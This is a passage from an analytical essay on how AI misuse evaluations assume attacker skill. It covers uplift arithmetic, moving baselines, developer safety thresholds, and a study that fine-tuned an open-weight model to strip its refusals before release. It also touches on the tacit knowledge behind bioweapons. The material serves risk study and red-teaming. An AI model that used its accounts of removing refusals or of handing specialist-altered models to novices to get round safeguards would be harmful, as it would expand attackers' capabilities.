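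A design basis threat only partly answers Herley's objection. If nobody attacks a plant for forty years, its owner still won't know whether the regulator assumed too strong an attacker. But officials have to record why they excluded an adversary and reconsider when they get new information, and they can explicitly weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. Outsiders are less able to check their reasoning, because the IAEA advises states to protect the design basis threat as sensitive information.

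### From defences to AI models

The premise that defenders don't choose their attackers applies even more strongly to AI models. An ordinary internet user is fairly safe because attackers are few and mostly busy with other targets. The developer of a popular model lacks that protection because all the attackers can use the same model. If one user in a million is both skilled and malicious, a model with a hundred million users has a hundred such users.

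The evidence that attackers can buy skill comes from cybercrime, and it applies less well to laboratory work. A seller can put a cybercrime expert's work into a program and copy it for every customer, but a laboratory technique is harder to package. RuMarket's prices are therefore not evidence of what a would-be poisoner could buy. A model is also a new way to acquire skill, so an evaluator who assumes that the attacker already has it may overlook what the model supplies.

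Whether underestimating attackers is worse than overestimating them depends on the harm. For help with a pathogen that could kill thousands, it is hard to see how excessive caution could do as much damage as too little. Excessive caution about software flaws means refusing daily requests from professionals who look for flaws in order to fix them. A developer that runs the model itself can start with strict rules and relax them as it learns how people use the model.

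The argument that a released model will outlast today's shortage of skilled attackers is stronger when its weights are open. Suppose a developer finds that only a specialist could make its model dangerous, and releases the weights because such specialists are rare. Hughes and colleagues describe communities that already retrain models and share or trade the results. One specialist's work could therefore reach many people who couldn't have done it themselves, much as an exploit kit does. A software company could respond with a patch, but the developer can't change the copies that other people hold. It has to consider the most skilled person who might ever work on the model, which is a reason to test open-weight models under worst-case assumptions before release.

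Some of that risk may fade if later models can do the same things better, since attackers would then gain little from the old one, but the developer can't be sure of this at release. The developer also can't easily do what the nuclear industry does and prepare only for attackers up to a fixed limit. A nuclear plant's owner can do this because the state has agreed to deal with anyone stronger. No government has the same control over what happens with a model once people anywhere in the world can download it.

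## Why assuming the skill hides what a model adds

A developer who prepares for the most skilled attacker still doesn't know how many more attacks will follow from releasing a model. Assuming that every attacker already has the necessary skill is a poor guide to that number, because it leaves out any skill attackers would get from the model.

### The arithmetic

The formula for marginal risk treated all attempts alike. To show where skill comes in, divide the people who might attack into groups with different levels of skill. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is then

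S = Σ n × r × p,

where n is the number of people in a group, r is the average number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the sum covers all the groups. Multiplying S by the average harm H from a successful attack gives the expected harm, and a model's marginal risk is the difference it makes to that figure.

An evaluator who assumes that everyone is an expert uses the experts' success rate, p, for every group, so the sum leaves out novices' success rates with and without the model. This assumption sets the gain from turning novices into capable attackers to zero, leaving only the improvement in experts' performance.

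In an invented example, there are 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts, and each person makes one attempt every 10,000 years on average. A new model raises the novices' chance of success from 0.1 to 2 per cent and the experts' from 20 to 21 per cent.

| Group | Attempts a year | Successes a year without the model | Successes a year with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Experts | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
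| **True total** | **10.1** | **0.030** | **0.221** |
| **Total if everyone is assumed expert** | **10.1** | **2.02** | **2.12** |

The model makes successful attacks about 7.4 times as common, raising the rate from one every 33 years to one every four and a half. An evaluator who assumed that every attacker already had the skill would expect about two a year with or without the model, and would conclude that the model made attacks only 1.05 times as common. That evaluator would overstate the risk before the release 67-fold and miss nearly all of the proportional increase that the release causes.

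Ratios can exaggerate a difference, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In absolute terms, the model adds 0.191 attacks a year, but the evaluator who assumes expertise finds 0.101, about half the true increase.

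The assumption understates the absolute gain when novices gain more percentage points from the model than experts do, as in this example (1.9 against 1), and overstates it when experts gain more. If the model instead raised the experts' success rate to 25 per cent, the true gain would be 0.195 attacks a year, but the evaluator would find 0.505. So the assumption isn't reliably cautious about what a model adds. An evaluator who makes it has no information about novices, and the result is right only if novices happen to gain as much as experts.

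Evaluators who counted only the thousand real experts would correctly estimate the experts' contribution at 0.001 attacks a year but miss the other 0.190.

### Groups with different training

A published estimate for biological attacks has the same structure. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) considers people acting alone or in very small groups and sorts them by training: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. If future AI systems coached people through both the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti estimates that the share able to produce a dangerous virus would rise from 20 to 40 per cent among the biologists, from 1 to 11 per cent among the graduates, and from 0.1 to 1 per cent among the rest.

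After allowing for planning failures and arrests, Righetti estimates that the number of people who could carry out the work would grow from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of such an attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the two larger groups. If Righetti had assumed that everyone was a trained biologist, the number of capable people would have started in the tens of millions and only doubled.

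These figures describe a scenario that assumes the ten-point gain among graduates. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual chance with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, gave lower median estimates, but these still rose sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

Cybersecurity researchers have begun to divide attackers in a similar way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates expected harm from the volume of attacks, their chance of success, the harm per attack and how widely a developer releases the model. It sorts attackers into five tiers, from many people with little skill to state-level operators. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's existing skills and resources to rungs on a ladder, where a model may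 add the missing ones. It recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. Those tests would supply a separate pair of success rates for each group, as the formula requires.

### Counting the model as part of the attacker's skill

Someone who favours the skill assumption can reply that it leaves open where the skill comes from. An evaluator could assume that a novice with a capable model is a skilled attacker because the model provides the skill.

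This gets the level of risk right. In the worked example, an evaluator who looks at novices and experts equipped with the model finds 0.221 successful attacks a year, and a designer of safeguards may not need to know more. But to measure what the model adds, the evaluator has to compare that figure with the number of successful attacks without the model. If attackers are assumed to have the skill even then, the novices' gain is zero again. Otherwise, the dispute shifts from the attackers' skill to the baseline, because the evaluator has to estimate what they could do with whatever else is available.

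As with the payroll records, the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Compared with a world that has only search engines, the new model would add 0.191 attacks a year. If a competitor's public model already gave novices a 1.8 per cent chance of success and experts 20.9 per cent, the new model would add only 0.020.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two choices a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, and a "pre-AI" baseline, which might include only the technology of 2023. It found that AI developers did not consistently specify which they used. A developer who chooses a post-AI baseline must still decide whether to include its own earlier models or only its competitors' models, a question that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also leaves open.

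### When the baseline moves

A post-AI baseline rises with every release. If ten successive models, instead of one, raise the number of attacks from 0.030 to 0.221 a year, each needs to increase it by only about 22 per cent over its predecessor. A developer that considers such an increase tolerable could approve all ten, although together they multiply the attacks by 7.4.

Several writers compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise unnoticed in this way, partly because developers have no shared baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk so they can compare each increase against it.

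The companies have a reasonable case for using competitors' models as a baseline, because one company's restrictions may protect few people if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a fixed historical baseline gives developers a consistent standard but could hold back those that keep to it.

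*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

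That judgement is difficult to make. Williams and colleagues point out that misuse would stay at the same level only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely, since one model may be good at a step that the other does badly. Unskilled attackers seem especially unlikely to meet the first two conditions. A professional can find an obscure open-weight model and set it up, while a novice may use only the best-known chatbot. An evaluator who assumes skilled attackers could therefore treat the competitor's model as a substitute when it isn't one for novices.

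Open-weight releases make a rising baseline more dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes letting a developer justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing open-weight models most intensively if they exceed the best closed models, and only lightly if they are well below them. It acknowledges that a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm may come later. As closed models improve, a model that would have received the most intensive testing one year could receive the lightest a few years later under this rule, though it would help a novice just as much.

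A rising baseline also makes the skill assumption look better than it is. As capable models spread, more novices can do what only experts could do before, so assuming that attackers are skilled becomes more accurate. An evaluator who then finds that the latest model adds little may be right about that model, but the same method also would have missed the skill that earlier models gave those novices.

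### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these quantities for nine kinds of cyberattack. They matched each kind to an attacker on RAND's scale, from amateurs sending phishing emails (OC1) to leading states engaged in espionage (OC5). For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they calculated its chance of success by multiplying the chances for the individual steps.

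Murray and colleagues took as their baseline a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They based it on historical rates, incident reports and expert advice, as the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. For the world with AI, they used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) made up of hacking problems, which they ranked by difficulty. They asked estimators how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve problems up to a given level. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimators' ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses. Murray and colleagues assumed throughout that attackers had full use of the model, without safeguards.

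They defined the growth in the number of attacks as

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker at baseline × attackers at baseline).

Volume uplift is the ratio by which n × r changes, and efficacy uplift is the same ratio for p. In the worked example, the novices' volume uplift is 1, because the same number of people try equally often, and their efficacy uplift is 20. Multiplying the two gives the change in a group's successful attacks.

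With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most for amateur phishing, which the estimators attributed to AI's help with researching victims and personalising emails. The number of attacks grew most for amateur phishing and for data theft by attackers one level above amateurs. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the increase in risk.

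That finding is weak evidence against the idea that novices gain most. Each level of attacker had different crimes and targets, so a difference between amateurs and spies may be a difference between phishing and espionage. The scenarios also left out attacks that are currently beyond the attacker, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. The volume formula couldn't have handled these attacks anyway. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs attempt it today, the baseline is zero, and no ratio can express the increase. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the case that matters most here, in which a model makes people dangerous who weren't before.

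The estimates are also uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts assessed only one scenario, in which an organised group attacks small firms with ransomware. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In the shared scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total losses were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

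The simulated experts even predicted that AI would reduce losses from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the model's narrower ranges, which lowered the averages relative to the baseline. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. AI models have also become much better at hacking since autumn 2025, so even estimates that were sound then would now be too low.

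### Whether attackers would bother

The formula also depends on how many people try, which no test of a model's abilities can measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers had neglected this number. Criminals adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. A model might perform an impressive task without meeting any of these conditions.

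The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, even though chatbots can write fluent phishing emails cheaply. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the attackers. They also cite Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, researchers who measured how convincing a model's emails were had measured the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the technology.

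Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of 2024 with a hundred technical questions that an attacker might ask during a break-in. The models answered at least 90 per cent of them, and between a third and just over half of the answers were correct. The researchers nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, mainly because a person needed technical knowledge to use such answers, so the models would not bring in many new attackers. They made this judgement about novices without including any in the test. They warned that a more accurate open-weight model without safety training might help novices more than they expected.

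Their objection applies to the worked example, which assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to attack. Novices might be less interested, or might not realise what the model could do for them. But they would have to attempt attacks 190 times less often than the experts before the experts accounted for half the increase. Righetti did assume that, without AI help, capable people in the less trained groups were 10 to 30 times less likely than the biologists to try, and the larger groups still produced most of the added risk.

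The model's reputation could also lead novices to try more often. If they tried twice as often, the total in the example would reach 0.421 attacks a year, 14 times the original level.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests gathering evidence about likely misuse in three stages: whether a system can do a harmful task at all, how well it performs compared with other tools, and whether anyone uses it that way. Testing with experts makes sense in the first stage, because their failure is better evidence than novices' failure that the system can't do the task. But it can't replace the second stage's comparison with other tools. The paper describes an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted attention from policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google.

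The third stage provides direct evidence of the attempt rate, and sometimes of who is making the attempts. It can also correct a bias that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring, in which analysts expect adversaries to misuse a system the way the analysts would. An expert evaluator could easily make this mistake by imagining only expert attackers. But many attackers escape detection, and those who get caught may be less skilled than the rest. People who ignored one model may also adopt the next. When a company runs a model itself, its staff can look for signs of misuse in the requests they receive. Once the weights are public, investigators have to rely on traces such as criminals' leaked chat logs and forum discussions.

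## The attackers that AI developers' evaluations assume

Large AI developers publish safety policies that state which capabilities would lead them to restrict a model. These policies are the best public evidence of which attackers the developers assume when they test for misuse. Most describe attackers in only a few words, and some don't describe them at all.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker from twelve developers' policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. Zhang looked at two kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These examples show how much the descriptions differ:

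| Developer | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Someone moderately skilled, such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree; for novel weapons, teams backed by experts | No description |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
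| Microsoft | From someone with a science or engineering education to someone with a relevant PhD | From a low-skilled attacker to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices with "a basic relevant technical background"; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker for either kind of misuse. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no description of an attacker, although they can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

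Even the more detailed descriptions leave the attacker's skill unclear. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors", which could mean someone with little money who is either a virologist or a novice. OpenAI's novice has a relevant technical background, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with "only introductory biology experience". Several developers also promise realistic tests, but Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing whom it represents.

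In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally set no threshold for advanced persistent threats. It suggested that these groups may gain less from a model at first, but acknowledged that they may be able to do the most harm. (Microsoft is an exception, since its highest level includes helping a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets.)

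Some of the policies have changed or soon will. Google DeepMind updated the version that Zhang quotes (Google DeepMind, 2025) on 17 April 2026, four days before Zhang's cut-off, adding a new kind of threshold called a tracked capability level. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its policy (Constantin, 2026), but in September it was still classifying models under the existing one.

### Describing an attacker by six attributes

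Zhang proposes that developers rate the attackers they are worried about on six attributes, and commit to those ratings before they run any tests:

- *Technical sophistication* is the ability to use, run or modify an AI model. It ranges from typing prompts into a chatbot to making breakthroughs in the field.
- *Prior domain knowledge* is expertise in the harmful field itself, apart from anything AI can provide.
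- *Organizational capacity* ranges from one person or a tiny cluster to an institution with a hundred or more members.
- *Operational infrastructure* ranges from what anyone can get to large, purpose-built facilities.
- *Financial capacity* ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- *Time horizon* ranges from less than a day to more than six months.

Infrastructure has four levels and the other attributes have five. Technical sophistication corresponds roughly to elicitation skill, and prior domain knowledge to domain skill. Zhang rates each attribute separately, so an attacker can score high on one and low on another, which RAND's single scale doesn't allow.

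One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone. Zhang puts the researcher at level 3 for domain knowledge, level 2 for infrastructure because of access to a shared university laboratory, and the lowest level for money and organisation. The researcher is at level 4 for time, having pursued the plan for months. Zhang concludes that a test with second-year undergraduates would be a poor guide to what this person could do. Participants should instead have expertise such as a PhD, Zhang argues, and the test should focus on help with planning rather than recall of facts.

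The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. Zhang rates the researcher's technical sophistication at level 2, which means running a model on one's own equipment, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which is level 1. At level 1, the researcher depends on a company that can refuse requests or close the account, while at level 2 they could use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. In a second example, Zhang calls a criminal gang's fluency with AI "intermediate" but rates it "advanced". If Zhang has trouble rating this attribute, two companies could easily rate the same attacker differently. Still, readers can see the mismatch only because Zhang wrote the ratings down, and a phrase like "medium-skilled" would have hidden it.

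### What each kind of test takes for granted

Developers test for misuse in three main ways, each with its own assumptions about the attacker.

In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out tasks with no human user. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems that come up in the laboratory, written by virologists with doctoral-level training. These tests have no attacker, so the skill that the testers contribute is easy to overlook. The testers choose the prompts and tools and decide how many attempts the model gets. Each choice implies an assumption about the attacker's patience, money, and skill at drawing out the model's abilities.

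Writing the questions also takes some domain skill. A virologist who describes a failed experiment has already noticed which details matter, and a novice in the same situation might leave them out. A high score therefore shows that the model can answer an expert's question, but not that a novice would know to ask it.

In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker, tries to get dangerous help from the model, and judges how good that help is. Experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 this way found that it could speed up their research but not produce truly novel insights. Such tests are useful evidence of how much a model helps experts, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps novices, because an expert can correct a model's mistake almost without thinking.

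Trials with novices measure uplift directly, but they measure the person and the model together. If participants do badly, the model may lack the knowledge, or the participants may have asked the wrong questions or ignored a correct answer. Zhang notes that the results also depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. A one-afternoon trial with students could miss what a patient attacker would learn in three months.

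### Thresholds defined by skill

Some developers specify the attacker's skill in their risk thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline is what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so it stays fixed as newer models appear. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can create a biological threat without human intervention.

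OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High capability level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Assuming that attackers already have the skill they need would make the High threshold for biology meaningless, because there would be no novices left to help. A developer who does count novices still has to decide how many of them a model must help to reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. For the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees in Righetti's estimate, that would be 2,000 people or all 20 million.

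The two levels also leave out a model that would make trained biologists much more likely to succeed with a known pathogen but wouldn't help novices or produce anything new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for these weapons. The lowest tier includes minor help for experts, but no tier clearly covers major help for experts with known threats.

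Anthropic also associates known weapons with less skilled attackers and new weapons with more skilled ones. In the April 2026 version of its policy, as Zhang quotes it, the threshold for non-novel weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and the threshold for novel weapons concerns attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

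Anthropic warned in February, in its system card for Opus 4.6, that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Once a model has passed the threshold for helping novices, the developer mainly needs to know how much it helps experts. Testers can then reasonably assume an expert attacker, because the developer has already accepted that novices using the model are a danger.

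The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, include a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the assistance, so the risk could involve a novice or a trained scientist. But the same expert-level answer may greatly expand what a novice can do while giving a specialist no new information. OpenAI's governance framework makes this distinction by defining its higher tiers in terms of novices and experts.

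For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra had done so by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. This applied to Astra "with the right tools and access", which somebody still has to provide. A person who uses such a model may need no domain skill, but whoever sets it up needs some elicitation skill.

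### Skilled with models, unskilled in biology

Many evaluations similarly assume that the attacker can get the best out of a model but knows little about the field. Zhang points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about novices, yet OpenAI's policy is to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors".

The clearest case is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI carried out before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could alter an existing one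 extensively.

The researchers made one version for biology and another for hacking, and also trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests, which covered tacit knowledge, and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

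The additional training made little difference to hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They noted that a well-funded attacker might manage that many while privately searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

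According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

For hacking, the researchers didn't need the split assumption, because they expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to expand their operations. For biology, the threshold concerned novices, but the study's attacker was a wealthy machine-learning specialist. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of the biological training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They say this helps them estimate the "upper bound" on how much the model could help novices.

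### One attacker or two

The attacker in the biology part of the study is unlikely to be one person, because anyone who can retrain a large model and spend a million dollars on it could also hire a biologist. The description better fits two people, a specialist who prepares the model and a novice who uses it. With an open-weight model, they never have to meet. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published versions of many open models that no longer refuse requests.

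ENISA's smartcard method also separates devising an attack from repeating it. Tests of safeguards usually assume a skilled opponent because one person who gets past a safeguard can share the method with everyone else.

Zhang suggests matching the effort put into elicitation to the attacker's technical level, so a test for attackers with basic skills might use only prompts. This is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. But with an open-weight model, a novice can use work that a specialist has shared without understanding it, so a prompts-only test could badly underestimate the danger.

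A specialist can pass on only some of their skill to a novice. In the OpenAI study, most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and using a web browser, and a specialist could give a novice both as a finished product. But the specialist cannot pass on the judgement needed to choose the next question or notice a wrong answer. That part of elicitation skill depends on domain skill, so an evaluator who assumes that a novice always asks good questions also assumes that the novice knows some biology.

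The split assumption is therefore safer for ruling out a danger than for measuring it. If a model fails even after specialists have done everything they can to improve it, a novice is unlikely to do better with it. A developer may sensibly add safeguards as a precaution if the model succeeds, but still won't know how many novices could succeed with it. Wallace and colleagues tested the model without novices, so their study couldn't measure uplift.

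Even the gpt-oss study's upper bound may be too low. The researchers warned that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that more training on biological texts might have improved the model further. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later be able to do. This is compatible with the study's upper bound if that bound is a rough limit on what attackers could get from gpt-oss with the methods of 2025. But people can go on improving a published model for years, and a novice in 2030 could use whatever version the best specialist has made by then.

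## What expertise consists of, and which parts a model can supply

Someone can know a great deal about a field and still be unable to do its practical work. A home brewer, for example, needs at least six kinds of skill:

- *Facts*, such as the temperature at which yeast dies.
- *Written procedures*, such as a recipe.
- *Diagnosing failures*, such as working out why a batch turned sour.
- *Manual skill*, such as moving beer between vessels without contaminating it.
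- *Judgement about what to try*, such as whether to change the yeast or the temperature next time.
- *Organising a project*, which matters once there are staff, suppliers and several batches to manage.

The brewer also needs malt, tanks and money, none of which is a skill, and under Prohibition an American brewer had to stay hidden as well. Attackers likewise need materials, equipment, money and secrecy. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to make nuclear weapons, including physicists, chemists and other specialists, but also plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test the device. Even if a model answered every question correctly, an attacker would still have to get the plutonium or enriched uranium some other way.

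But knowledge can lower some of these other barriers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, notes that some kinds of knowledge help an attacker get around a shortage of materials or equipment. It also warns that such shortages may ease as laboratories automate their work and accept more outside orders.

### Text, images and actions

A model can help by writing, by interpreting or producing images, or, if it is an agent, by acting. How much each of these contributes depends on the part of expertise:

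| Part of expertise | Text | Images | An agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Yes | Sometimes, as diagrams | Can look up what the model doesn't know |
| Written procedures | Yes, but someone must adapt them to local conditions | Can show what each stage should look like | Can carry out those that need only a computer |
| Diagnosing failures | Yes, if the user reports the right details | Can reveal details the user left out | Can run checks on a computer or a connected instrument |
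| Manual skill | General advice only | Can reveal visible mistakes, but not how something feels or smells | Only through a robot that someone has set up |
| Judgement about what to try | Often, but a novice may not recognise bad advice | Little | Can try many options where failure is quick and cheap |
| Organising a project | Plans and schedules | Little | Can assign and track tasks, but can't make people cooperate |

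In a cyberattack nearly all the work happens on a computer, so manual skill hardly matters. Some biological work also happens on computers. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents on specialist biological software and found that they could begin to operate it, which could help people who lack the expertise to use it themselves. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools don't remove the need for expertise because they require new expertise. The agents' results weaken this argument for software, because an agent can take over some of the work of learning it, but the argument may still hold for tools at a laboratory bench.

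Manual skill is the hardest part for a model to supply. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how biologists learn to use a pipette, a device for moving small, precise amounts of liquid. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before a transfer works. A written protocol may say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the molecule, the volume and the thickness of the liquid. Experienced workers can also smell that a culture is contaminated before anything looks wrong, which a model working from photographs could not do.

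Robots may eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which a model directed a laboratory robot while a human assistant told it where the materials were and sent it webcam photographs. Someone still had to own and set up the robot. Olvera reports that experts must calibrate automated laboratories for each new kind of work. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day.

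One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, thought it exaggerated the difficulty. The reader wrote that basic coordination and knowledge of the pipette are enough for most solutions, and that a first-year chemistry course teaches students to spot the measurement errors Olvera describes. So some manual skill is ordinary, and a determined person can learn it in a few months.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

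People who doubt that models can turn novices into weapon makers often point to tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made an influential version of this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information or instructions "that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can therefore store and copy.

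MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their case in The Independent. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project first thought that producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. If designers pass on much of what they know only by working together, that knowledge could disappear once nobody designs weapons. This is the "uninvention" in MacKenzie and Spinardi's title.

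Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a similar argument about biological weapons. *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) uses the American and Soviet programmes to argue that even a programme with the necessary information and expertise can fail. A later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies this argument to AI. It describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon to be produced at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory received samples and extensive protocols but could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside its staff. Production took five years, much of which the staff spent adapting the protocol to local equipment, conditions and skills.

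The article distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Personal knowledge comes from years of practice, and some of it is unconscious, so an expert may not realise that a habit matters. Communal knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it, and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's ways of working and reasoning. A covert group has particular trouble building any of these, because its precautions against detection also make it harder for members to learn from each other.

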